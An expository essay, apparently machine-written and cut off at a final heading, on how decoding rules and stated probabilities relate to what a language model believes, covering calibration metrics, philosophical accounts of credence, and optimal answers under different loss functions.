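# Which decoding rule faithfully reports what a language model believes

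## How a language model's probabilities become an answer

A language model is a computer program that takes in a piece of text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Their users usually see only one text, which a separate procedure called the decoding rule produces from the probabilities. Some decoding rules search for the most probable output, and others draw an output at random. A user can also ask the model to state how likely its answer is to be right. These methods can give the user quite different impressions of how sure the same model was.

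Suppose a user asks a language model what year a little-known composer was born, and the model assigns probabilities of 0.40 to 1958, 0.25 to 1961, 0.20 to 1965 and 0.15 to 1971. According to these probabilities, 1958 is the best guess but is more likely to be wrong than right. The user can't tell this from the answer, which is just a sentence with a year in it.

### Tokens and the chain rule

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) gives the usual vocabulary size as between ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens. At each position in a text, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive probabilities that add up to 1. The decoding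 rule picks one token, the program appends it to the text, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text.

The probability of a whole string follows from the chain rule of probability. Multiply the probability of the first token by the probability of the second given the first, then by the probability of the third given the first two, and so on to the end:

P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

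What this looks like for a year depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. *Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation* (2024) uses the example of 2022, which can be a single token under one scheme and four separate digits under another. *TokSuite* (2025) describes a further scheme that first cuts long numbers into groups of three digits. With single-digit tokens, and assuming that the model writes the year and nothing else, the composer's most probable year works out as

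P(1958) = P(1) × P(9 | 1) × P(5 | 19) × P(8 | 195) = 1 × 1 × 0.40 × 1 = 0.40

All four candidate years begin with 19, so the model gives those two digits a probability of 1. For the third digit, the probabilities are 0.40 for 5, 0.45 for 6 (0.25 for 1961 plus 0.20 for 1965) and 0.15 for 7.

The full distribution over longer texts is too large to list. Aboulalaâ calculates that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of a hundred tokens. A language model instead computes probabilities for the next token, given the text so far. Aboulalaâ therefore objects to the common phrase that a language model predicts "the next best word". The model gives every word a probability, and choosing one is a separate decision with its own standard of success.

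### Decoding rules

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step and never revises earlier choices. With single-digit tokens, it writes 1, then 9, then 6 (because 0.45 is greater than 0.40), then 1 (because 1961 is more probable than 1965). The answer is 1961, although 1958 is the most probable year. If the tokenizer had made each year a single token, greedy decoding would have returned 1958 from the same probabilities.

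Beam search reduces this risk by keeping a fixed number of partial texts. With room for two, it keeps both 196 and 195 after the third digit, extends each, compares the complete years and returns 1958. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, reports that beam search consistently finds more probable sequences than greedy search but cannot guarantee the most probable one. People rarely attempt an exact search because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, according to *Lec 10*, a set of Columbia University lecture notes on text generation. The notes use "mode-seeking" for every rule that aims at the most probable output, since the mode of a distribution is its most probable value. Beam search does well in translation and summarization, but Aboulalaâ reports that it had disappeared from conversational systems by 2026.

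Suppose from here on that the tokenizer keeps each year whole, so that greedy decoding and beam search both return 1958.

Plain sampling draws each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, one per token, with each piece's length proportional to its token's probability. The piece for 1958 is the longest, at 40% of the line, but the dart still misses it 60% of the time. Sampling token by token also draws each whole text with exactly the probability the model gives it, because by the chain rule that probability is the product of the probabilities used at each step. The drawback is that sampling sometimes picks implausible tokens. If these together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a 500-token text will almost certainly contain at least one, and the model then conditions everything that follows on the mistake.

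Developers commonly use three settings to keep such tokens out. Temperature divides the scores by a number T before the softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. A temperature below 1 favours tokens that were already probable, and sampling approaches greedy decoding as T approaches 0. Temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more even. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and draws from them. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

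In the composer's case, top-k with k = 2 keeps 1958 and 1961. Top-p with p = 0.8 keeps three years, because the first two have a combined probability of only 0.65. The advantage of top-p is that the number of options it keeps changes with the context. Almost any fixed k keeps implausible words after "The capital of France is", but the same k may exclude good ones after "The story begins with". All three settings alter the probabilities before the draw, so answers no longer come up at the rates the model's own distribution implies.

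Users have less and less control over decoding settings. Aboulalaâ gives 1.0 as the default temperature in the programming interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose consumer chatbots run on undisclosed settings. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports a temperature of 0.6 for its web interface. Starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash, Google ignores temperature, top-p and top-k when a developer sends them, and its later models will reject requests that include them. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) state that the same three settings can cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, still lists temperature and top-p, along with an option that returns the log probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, though support varies by model.

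### A probability written as text

Someone who cannot see the model's probabilities can ask the model for one. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) used a prompt that asks for the model's best guess and a number between 0.0 and 1.0 for how likely that guess is to be right. The model might then answer the composer question with "1958" followed by "0.4". The 0.4 is a stated probability, which papers usually call verbalized confidence.

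The model produces the 0.4 the same way it produces the 1958. It computes probabilities for the possible next tokens, some of which are numerals, and the decoding rule picks among them. No step copies the probability it computed for 1958 into the reply, so a model that gives 1958 a probability of 0.40 can still write "0.9" next to it.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, list the stated probability as one of at least three signals of confidence. The others are the token probability, which the model computes whether or not it is asked for its confidence, and behaviour such as hedging or declining to answer. They caution against substituting one for another, because a model's token probabilities can match its accuracy well while its stated probabilities do not, or the reverse. Users and most other software receive the text rather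 than the token probabilities.

### From strings to answers

The composer example has so far treated a year and a string of text as the same thing, but a model that writes sentences can express one answer as several different strings, each with its own probability. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that, asked for the capital of France, may reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris".

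The answer distribution gives each answer the total probability of all the strings that express it. Suppose the bare reply "1958" has a probability of 0.18, "He was born in 1958" has 0.12, and all other wordings with that year have a total of 0.10. The answer 1958 then has a probability of 0.40, though its most probable wording has only 0.18. The most probable string need not contain the most probable answer. Nakkiran and colleagues define this distribution with a function that groups all possible outputs by meaning, then sum the probabilities within each group. The full sum is infeasible to compute, so they estimate it by drawing many outputs at temperature 1, having a second model extract a short answer from each, and counting how often each answer appears.

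Reasoning adds another layer. Many current models write out a chain of intermediate steps, a reasoning trace, before they give an answer, and the trace affects which answer follows. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, write the probability of an answer *a* to a question *x* as a sum over all traces *z*:

m(a | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) × P(a | x, z)

Suppose only two traces are possible, each with a probability of 0.5, and the model gives 1958 a probability of 0.7 after the first and 0.1 after the second. The answer distribution then gives 1958 a probability of 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40, but the token probability at the end of any single reply is 0.7 or 0.1. As Arzhantsev and colleagues point out, a single completion shows one trace and hides the support that an answer would have received from the others. An older method, introduced in *Self-Consistency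 Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), avoids this problem by drawing several traces and taking a majority vote over the final answers. Voting works for an answer such as a year, but it works less well for a computer program or a proof, because two correct solutions seldom match word for word.

The probability a model gives an answer also depends on the prompt. Kim and Kang took answers that five open models had given to questions from four datasets and measured each answer's average token probability after different prompts. The mean was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. A token probability therefore means little without knowing what text came before the answer.

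### Calibration, ECE and AUROC

A report of confidence is faithful if it matches the model's own state, and calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. A report can be calibrated without being faithful. Suppose a model gives the answer 1958 a probability of 0.40 but writes "0.9". The report is unfaithful, but it is still calibrated if the model is right on 90% of the questions where it writes "0.9".

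A model is calibrated if, among 100 answers to which it attaches a confidence of 0.40, about 40 are correct. A single answer therefore cannot confirm or refute a model's calibration. Training does not target calibration directly. Aboulalaâ stresses that training pushes a model's probabilities towards how often each token comes next, and a false statement can be a very common continuation.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy, and zero is the best possible score. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. If a model gives 60 answers at 0.9 confidence and gets 45 right (75%), and gives 40 answers at 0.4 confidence and gets 18 right (45%), the gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05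 = 0.11.

A model can have an ECE of zero even if its confidence doesn't help the user tell right answers from wrong ones. The model in the example got 63 of its 100 answers right, so its ECE would have been zero if it had attached 0.63 to every answer. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, penalizes this. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that ECE depends on how the researcher draws the bins.

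AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. With two right answers at 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones at 0.7 and 0.3, the right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and the model with 0.63 on everything would get that score, since ties count as half. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all four would leave it at 0.75 but change the ECE.

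Developers rarely publish these figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. The report on the much older GPT-4 included some.

### One composer, three reports

Mode-seeking decoding returns "1958" every time the user asks. The user learns that 1958 is the most probable year, but not by how much, because a model that gave 1958 a probability of 0.99 would have produced the same text.

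With plain sampling, the user sees "1958" 40% of the time and some other year 60% of the time. Like greedy decoding, a single draw gives the user one year and no sign that others were possible. Two independent draws would agree only 28.5% of the time (0.40² + 0.25² + 0.20² + 0.15²), and twenty draws would on average give 1958 eight times, 1961 five times, 1965 four times and 1971 three times. The spread of these answers would show the user the model's uncertainty, but producing them would take twenty times as much computation as a single draw.

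A reply with a stated probability might read "1958, with a probability of 0.4". This gives the user both the leading answer and its uncertainty, and a longer reply could list all four years with their probabilities. These numbers may not be reliable, though, because the model generated them as text and could have generated different ones.

So which of the three, if any, faithfully conveys that the model had 1958 at 0.40 and three other years not far behind?

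## What counts as a language model's belief

Whether a report of uncertainty is faithful depends on what it has to match. The composer example treated the answer distribution, which gives 1958 a probability of 0.40, as the model's own view. But 0.40 is the probability that the model will produce a text that gives 1958 as the answer, and this can differ greatly from the model's confidence in that answer. For example, a quiz contestant who is 40% sure of a year, and has no better guess, will say that year every time they are asked.

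### Three distributions for one coin

*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) separates three distributions that researchers often treat as one. The completion distribution gives the probability of each continuation of a text. The response distribution gives the probability of each reply from a system that is trying to reply well. The event distribution gives the probability of each outcome in the world.

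Wagner and Abend give the example of a coin that lands heads more often than tails, say 60% of the time. A model that completes the sentence "The coin landed on" should match how often writers put "heads" there, which depends on writing habits as well as on how coins land. Wagner and Abend cite a 2025 experiment in which models favoured heads even when the prompt described the coin as fair, so the completion probability might be 0.8. A model that has to predict an unseen toss does best by answering "heads" every time, which gives heads a response probability of 1. To get the event probability, which is 0.6, Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to write the number down, which they call second-order prediction.

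Completion probabilities would match event probabilities if the training text consisted only of faithful reports of what happened, in the right proportions, but ordinary text does not meet this condition. Wagner and Abend mention a finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention the colour of yellow bananas.

Completion and response probabilities can differ even when the question is about text. When completing "The keys to the cabinet", a model should give "are" roughly the probability it has in real writing. If a user instead asks which word is most likely to come next, and "are" is the most common continuation, the best reply is always "are". Hu and Levy wrote in 2023 that a perfect model would give identical probabilities in the two cases. Wagner and Abend reply that the gap Hu and Levy measured is not a defect, because the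 two prompts set different tasks.

For a question like the composer's birth year, the answer is already fixed, so a probability of 0.40 in the event distribution can only express how strongly some body of evidence supports 1958. In their formal analysis, Wagner and Abend distinguish the event probability from an agent's estimate of it. A report that matches the estimate is faithful, but it is calibrated only if the estimate matches the facts.

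### Why frequency need not equal confidence

Philosophers call a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1, a credence. Suppose a responder has credences p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on in the possible answers, and gives those answers with frequencies q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on. By its own estimate, the share of its replies that will be right is

expected accuracy = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + q₃p₃ + …

The responder's expected accuracy is an average of its credences, weighted by how often it gives each answer. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so the responder does best by always giving its top answer. With the composer's four probabilities as credences, always answering 1958 gives an expected accuracy of 40%, while answering each year in proportion to its credence gives 28.5%. For the coin, the figures are 60% and 52%.

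A responder that aims for accuracy therefore gives the same answer every time, whether its credence in that answer is 0.40 or 0.99. Wagner and Abend apply this to the question "When was Mark Bils born?", which comes from a 2024 paper by Yona, Aharoni and Geva. One model replies "March 22, 1958", and another gives the same date but adds that it is not sure. If neither model has a better candidate, both should give that date on every attempt, and the second model's hedge can be honest even though its answer never varies. Yona and colleagues treated the probability that a model generates an answer as its confidence in that answer, so they would count the hedge as unnecessary. Wagner and Abend call it a category error to compare hedges with generation probabilities in this way.

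The arithmetic is sound, but how far it applies to an actual model depends partly on the decoding rule. Accuracy only requires the model and the decoding rule together to produce the top answer. Greedy decoding selects that answer, so the model can keep 1958 at 0.40 without any loss of accuracy. Wagner and Abend's definitions allow this, since they describe a predictor as a decision function applied to a learned distribution. Their argument applies to the model's probabilities only when something samples from them, as the main programming interfaces do by default.

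What the model's training rewarded also matters. Pretraining rewards matching text, and some of that text comes from people who vary their guesses. Wagner and Abend note that humans tend to add randomness to their choices even when making predictions. Tuning on rewards favours putting all the probability on the best response, but developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the pretrained distribution, so a tuned model can end up anywhere in between. If tuning raised the probability of 1958 from 0.40 to 0.75, a user couldn't tell how much of the new figure reflected confidence and how much reflected the pressure to settle on one answer.

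Wagner and Abend point out that the output probabilities of tuned models commonly exceed their accuracy, as one would expect if the models concentrated probability on their best guess. This evidence is weaker than they suggest, because an overconfident model would show the same pattern. They do establish that answer frequency isn't confidence by definition, so anyone who reads one as the other needs evidence that the two match for the model in question. Such evidence exists for some base models, whose answer frequencies track their accuracy.

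A model's answers can also vary for reasons other than doubt. Wagner and Abend imagine a model that copies the spread of opinion in a 2022 survey of American adults: 80% of its replies say the Earth is round, 10% say it is flat and 10% express uncertainty. About one user in ten would read a confident statement that the Earth is flat. These frequencies would accurately describe the population, but the scientific evidence available to a model would not justify that much uncertainty.

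### Whether there are credences to report

All this assumes that a language model has credences. Keeling and Street (2024) defend three claims about that assumption in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*.

Keeling and Street's semantic claim is that researchers who attribute confidence to a model generally mean it literally. Researchers attribute confidence in propositions about the world, such as that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, which suggests they mean more than next-token probabilities. They also say they want models to be honest about their internal states, so they probably don't mean just any usefully calibrated number. Keeling and Street quote a 2022 warning by Lin, Hilton and Evans that a model could be calibrated "by simply imitating a calibrated individual". The warning makes sense only if the model might have some confidence of its own to report.

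Their metaphysical claim is that language models plausibly have credences, though this is unproven. A credence is a degree of belief, which they take to be a real internal state that helps cause behaviour, as in people. The best evidence they find comes from probes, small networks that researchers train to predict from a model's internal activity whether a sentence is true. Probes do better than chance, so the activity carries information about truth. But probes would also succeed if the model had desires that happened to correlate with truth, and even a belief-like state might not come in degrees, as a credence must.

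Later work has strengthened part of this case. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) conclude that language models meet five conditions from philosophical theories of representation. One of their examples is a small model trained only on lists of Othello moves. Probes could read the state of each square on the board from the model's activity with an error rate of 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have beliefs, because belief also requires stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence on those inconclusive. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) similarly proposes that, to count as a belief, an internal state should be accurate, coherent and uniform across subjects, and the model should use it.

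Keeling and Street's epistemic claim is that even if language models have credences, the usual measurements may miss them. A stated probability is drawn at random, so the model might have written another number. Keeling and Street suggest an easy remedy, which is to ask many times and see where the numbers cluster. Another measurement counts how often the model gives each answer when asked the same question repeatedly, but these counts depend on temperature and truncation, which the user chooses and which can't change what the model believes. They think plain sampling removes this distortion because it uses the probabilities the model learned in training. They still see no reason to think that the resulting frequencies reveal credences, and Wagner and Abend's argument gives a reason why they might not.

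### From "Yes" to a credence

Token probabilities are also difficult to interpret as credences because credences apply to propositions, not tokens. Keeling and Street look for a bridge principle, a rule for converting token probabilities into credences, and reject three candidates. Suppose someone asks a model "Was the composer born in 1958?" and the probabilities for the start of the reply are 0.24 for "Yes", 0.04 for other affirmations, 0.42 for "No" and its equivalents, 0.20 for words such as "probably" and "unlikely", and 0.10 for everything else.

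The simple bridge principle equates the model's credence with the probability it assigns to "Yes", which gives 0.24. It fails because counting only "Yes" is arbitrary when "sure" and "absolutely" affirm the proposition just as well.

The additive principle adds the probabilities of all affirmations, giving a credence of 0.28. But models also assign some probability to replies that neither affirm nor deny anything, such as "triangle" and "Basingstoke" (Keeling and Street's examples). Affirmations and denials together have a probability of only 0.70 here, so the credences in 1958 and in some other year would not add up to 1.

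The normalised principle divides the affirmations by the affirmations and denials together:

credence = P(affirm) / (P(affirm) + P(deny)) = 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.42) = 0.40

This happens to match the figure from the answer distribution, but it ignores the 0.20 probability on "probably" and "unlikely". Keeling and Street object that those words also express attitudes to the proposition. If "Yes" and "No" count because of what they mean, the hedges should count too, and there is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". A second objection to any such principle is that rewording the question changes the probabilities, and there is no reason to treat one wording as the right one. Kim and Kang's comparison of prompts shows how large such effects can be.

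In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) had defended essentially the normalised formula a month earlier. They deliberately exclude hedges because, if "I am sure" helped determine a model's credence, nobody could ask whether the model was entitled to say it. The credence would partly consist of the hedge. They instead fix the credence first, then treat agreement between the hedge and the credence as a norm that a rational speaker should meet.

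That is a good reason to distinguish the two, but the formula can still give odd results. If a model replies "Probably not" 90% of the time, "Yes" 1% of the time and "No" 0.1% of the time, the formula gives it a credence of 0.91 in a proposition that it nearly always calls improbable. Wagner and Abend's argument raises a more serious problem. A responder with a credence of 0.40 in the answer 1958 maximises its accuracy by answering "No" every time, and all three principles would then assign it a credence of 0.

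Hofweber and colleagues accept that their formula covers only "revealed belief", the belief that shows in a model's answers, and would fail for a model that lies. They also doubt that base models have beliefs at all. They argue that a belief is defective if it is false, whereas a base model's internal state is defective only if it predicts text badly. Training for truthfulness can make truth the standard for such states, though human raters may instead reward what they believe to be true. If this is right, reward training may be what turns a model's states into beliefs, but it may also push the model's answer frequencies away from its confidence.

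### Belief as a way to predict behaviour

Interpretationism is a view in the philosophy of mind associated with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) defines it roughly as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well. It doesn't require a rule linking tokens to propositions, or a particular internal state for each belief. A model would have a credence of 0.40 in 1958 if that number best accounted for its answers, stated probabilities and choices taken together.

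One worry is that this account attributes beliefs to too many things, since one can describe a thermostat as believing that the room is cold. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) reports Dennett's answer that such a description counts only if it explains the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact does. It also distinguishes pure interpretationism, which requires only that the system fit the description, from a supplemented version that adds background conditions.

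Interpretationism has the advantage that researchers can test it. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, put 16 different prompts to nine models about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked how likely something was, and others asked for a decision. For each case, Smolin and Wilder inferred one hidden number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as a degree of belief. For yes-or-no decisions they required that

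logit P(yes) = α + β × logit(z), with β > 0

where logit(z) is the logarithm of z / (1 − z). The formula lets each prompt have its own threshold and its own amount of noise, but a higher z must always make "yes" more likely. They then used a model's answers to some prompts to infer z and predict its answers to the others.

For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable. Allowing two hidden numbers per case did not detectably improve the predictions. In the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of the full set of answers, so an observer can learn most of what they need to know about such a model's choices from the probability it states. The scale of z is less informative because Smolin and Wilder set it by assuming that the stated probability equals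 z on average.

They also asked whether a belief belongs to the model or to one run of it. For each case, they had a model write five separate passages of reasoning, then sampled several stated probabilities after each. About half of the variation in these probabilities came from differences between the passages. In the composer example, too, the model gave 1958 a different probability after each of two reasoning traces. If a user sees the first trace and reads "0.7", that number faithfully reports the run's belief but is misleading about the model's. The philosopher David Chalmers argues for the narrower unit in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, where he says that people talk to a virtual entity tied to a conversation thread.

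The decoding rule may be part of the system that holds the beliefs. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, holds that the concept of belief is tied to behaviour, and that a bare language model does nothing until it is part of a larger system such as a chatbot. On this view, switching a chatbot from sampling to greedy decoding changes the system whose beliefs are in question, even though the model's probabilities stay the same.

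None of this will satisfy someone who thinks of a credence as an inner cause of behaviour. Keeling and Street argue that researchers attribute credences to learn how a model works, which a number inferred from its choices cannot show if it causes nothing. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. Chalmers avoids the dispute by speaking of "quasi-beliefs". Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that philosophers must eventually decide whether a quasi-belief is an actual belief, since even ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could be said to have quasi-desires. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), a satirical dialogue, the speaker tries replacing "belief" with "probability distribution", "belief-like representation" and "risk representations", and the audience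 objects to each. Choosing a decoding rule doesn't require settling this dispute, because one can check whether a stated 0.4 fits a model's other behaviour without deciding whether that pattern of behaviour counts as a belief.

### Three tests of a report

A model's report of its uncertainty can be faithful to its answer distribution or to the degree of belief that best explains its choices. The report is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. In the invented cases below, each model writes a probability next to its answer, and "share right" is its accuracy over many similar questions.

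| Case | Answer distribution | Belief that fits its choices | Share right | Stated probability | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied misprint | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.95 | Distribution and choices |
| Accuracy-seeking responder | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Choices and truth |
| Transcriber | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.40 | Distribution only |
| Imitator | 0.30 or 0.90 | 0.30 or 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Truth only |

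In the case of the copied misprint, one reference work printed a wrong year and hundreds of websites repeated it. The model gives that year almost every time, would bet on it, and reports it. The report is faithful in both senses, but anyone who relies on it will usually get the year wrong.

The accuracy-seeking responder is in the same position as the quiz contestant. Its stated probability of 0.40 is honest and calibrated, but a researcher who took the answer distribution as the standard would judge it badly underconfident. The transcriber's stated 0.40 matches its answer distribution exactly, but it makes choices as if 1958 had a probability of 0.70, so a user who predicted those choices from the stated 0.40 would make mistakes.

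A model that imitates careful writers may learn from them that about 60% is the right level of confidence for the birth years of minor composers, and so write "0.6" every time. Suppose it assigns its answer a probability of 0.30 on half of these questions and 0.90 on the other half, and is right at those rates. It is then right 60% of the time overall, so the stated 0.6 is calibrated. But its AUROC is 0.5, as it would be for any constant, which shows that the stated confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

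A model that was better at imitating talk about belief would be harder to detect, and *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to take that possibility seriously. The paper tested 12 models on sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which can be true but which nobody can sensibly assert. The models largely recognised that the sentences were odd, and accepted them far more often when the speaker was only reading the first part aloud. But their judgements about what a speaker might believe did not fit their judgements about what that speaker would say, and their written reasoning applied a remembered rule about such sentences. The result shows that a model can handle the language of belief well without working from the speaker's state of mind. It does not show that models' statements about their own confidence are imitations, because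 the speaker in these tests was an invented person called Robin.

Suppose a model has learned how confident a good music historian would be about each composer's dates, and states that confidence as its own, giving 0.95 for famous composers and 0.3 for obscure ones. If the model knows roughly as much as the historian, its numbers will be well calibrated and will separate right answers from wrong ones. We can detect the imitation only where their knowledge differs. For example, if the model never properly learned a famous composer's birth year, it still states 0.95, but twenty sampled answers include six different years.

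## What a single answer reveals under different loss functions

Suppose the composer probabilities are a model's credences, in whichever sense of the word one accepts, and the model has to name a single year. The best year to name depends on the loss function, which specifies how bad each possible answer would be for each possible truth. The expected loss of an answer is its average loss, weighted by the credences, and the answer with the lowest expected loss is the Bayes act. The quiz contestant who gives the same year every time faces a loss function that penalizes a near miss as much as a wild guess.

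### Three best answers from one belief

Under 0-1 loss, a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer has a loss of 0. An answer with credence p therefore has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the Bayes act is the answer with the largest p, which is the mode. For the composer, the mode is 1958, with an expected loss of 0.60. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann, 2026) derives the same result for a language model's answer distribution and uses the lowest achievable expected loss, 1 − max p, as a measure of the model's uncertainty.

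Under absolute error, the loss is the number of years between the answer and the composer's birth year. Each year the answer moves later from 1958 adds a year of error if he was born in 1958 (probability 0.40) and removes one if he was born later (0.60), so the expected loss falls by 0.20 per year until the answer reaches 1961. Beyond 1961, each year adds a year of error if he was born in 1961 or earlier (0.65) and removes one if he was born later (0.35), so the expected loss rises by 0.30 per year. The expected loss is therefore lowest at 1961, which is the median because at least half of the probability lies on or before it and at least half on or after it.

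Under squared error, a miss of ten years costs a hundred times as much as a miss of one. If Y is the true year, μ is its mean and a is the answer, then

E[(Y − a)²] = Var(Y) + (a − μ)²

The answer affects only the last term, which is zero when a = μ. The Bayes act is therefore the mean, which is 0.40 × 1958 + 0.25 × 1961 + 0.20 × 1965 + 0.15 × 1971 = 1962.1, and its expected loss is the variance, 20.59. Rounded to a whole year, the best answer under squared error is 1962, to which the model assigns zero probability.

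The table compares these three answers with a year drawn at random from the model's own probabilities.

| Answer | Expected 0-1 loss | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 (mode) | 0.600 | 4.10 | 37.40 |
| 1961 (median) | 0.750 | 3.50 | 21.80 |
| 1962.1 (mean) | 1.000 | 3.83 | 20.59 |
| Random draw | 0.715 | 4.79 | 41.18 |

Under squared error, reporting the mode gives an expected loss about 80% higher than reporting the mean. But the mean would score zero on a quiz that credits only exact answers.

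A Bayes act can also be a reply that the model would never write. Tomov and colleagues consider questions with several right answers, such as which oceans border the United States, and assign a loss of one for each item that a list wrongly includes or leaves out. The best list contains every item with a probability of at least one half. Suppose a model gives a probability of one third each to "Pacific and Atlantic", "Pacific and Arctic" and "Atlantic and Arctic". Each ocean has a probability of two thirds, so the best list includes all three, although none of the model's replies does.

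*Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) tested decoding rules on tasks that included predicting the star rating of a product review, with absolute error as the loss. In the paper's worked example, a model gives one star a probability of 0.3, three stars 0.3 and five stars 0.4. The mode, five stars, has an expected error of 1.8 stars, while the median, three stars, has an expected error of 1.4. On 1,500 real reviews, using the median of 16 sampled ratings instead of greedy decoding reduced the average error from 0.495 to 0.474 stars for the smallest of three Google PaLM-2 models, but only from 0.294 to 0.291 for the largest.

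The gain shrinks, possibly because larger models sometimes spread their predictions less, and the mode, median and mean of a concentrated distribution lie close together. Lukasik and colleagues reweighted the samples to imitate a temperature of one quarter, so their figures don't show how well the models' unaltered probabilities would have done.

### What a random draw costs

Plain sampling is a randomised rule. If the answers have probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, and expected losses R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on, then

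expected loss of a draw = p₁R₁ + p₂R₂ + p₃R₃ + …

A draw's expected loss, like its expected accuracy, is an average over the answers that might come up, so under any loss function a draw does no better than the Bayes act. It does equally well only if every answer that might come up is a Bayes act. A draw can still beat a fixed answer that suits some other loss function. Under 0-1 loss, for example, a draw has an expected loss of 0.715, against 0.750 for always answering 1961.

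For squared error, the cost of drawing is exactly a factor of two. By the model's own probabilities, the drawn answer A and the true year Y have the same mean μ and the same variance, and they are independent of each other. Therefore

E[(Y − A)²] = E[Y²] + E[A²] − 2μ² = 2 Var(Y)

*Extending Model-x Framework to Missing Data* (2022) contains a short proof of this result for filling gaps in a dataset with random draws. For the composer, the result gives 2 × 20.59 = 41.18, which is worse than any of the three fixed answers in the table.

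Under 0-1 loss, a draw is right if it happens to match the truth, which has a probability of p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …, or Σp² for short. The error rate is therefore 1 − Σp². The draw and the truth can differ only if at least one of them differs from the mode, and each does so with probability 1 − max p. It follows that

1 − Σp² ≤ 2(1 − max p)

so sampling at most doubles the error rate of the mode. For the composer, the right-hand side is 1.2, which is no help, since an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bound becomes useful when the model is nearly sure. If the leading answer has a probability of 0.95, the mode is wrong 5% of the time and a draw is wrong at most 10% of the time.

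The model's own probabilities imply these error rates. They match the actual error rates if the model is calibrated for every answer it considers, not just the most probable one. On questions like the composer's, such a model is right 40% of the time if it gives the mode and 28.5% of the time if it samples an answer.

When a model is badly calibrated, a random draw can be right more often than the most probable answer, because the Bayes act relies on the model's own probabilities. In the case of the copied misprint, the leading year had a probability of 0.95 but was right on only 10% of similar questions. If the other 0.05 lay on the correct year whenever the leading year was wrong, a draw would be right 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14% of the time.

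People sometimes accept the doubled error so that a collection of answers has the right statistics, which no single answer can have. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017) studies this in the restoration of damaged or low-resolution images. The restoration with the lowest squared error is an average over possible originals, and a collection of such averages generally lacks the statistics of real images. Drawing one possible original at random for each image restores those statistics, at no more than twice the squared error. The methods that produced the most natural-looking pictures at the time had a root-mean-square error nearly √2 times that of the most accurate methods, or nearly twice the squared error. A user who sees only one sampled year gets the extra error without the benefit of accurate statistics.

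### Reading an answer whose loss function is unknown

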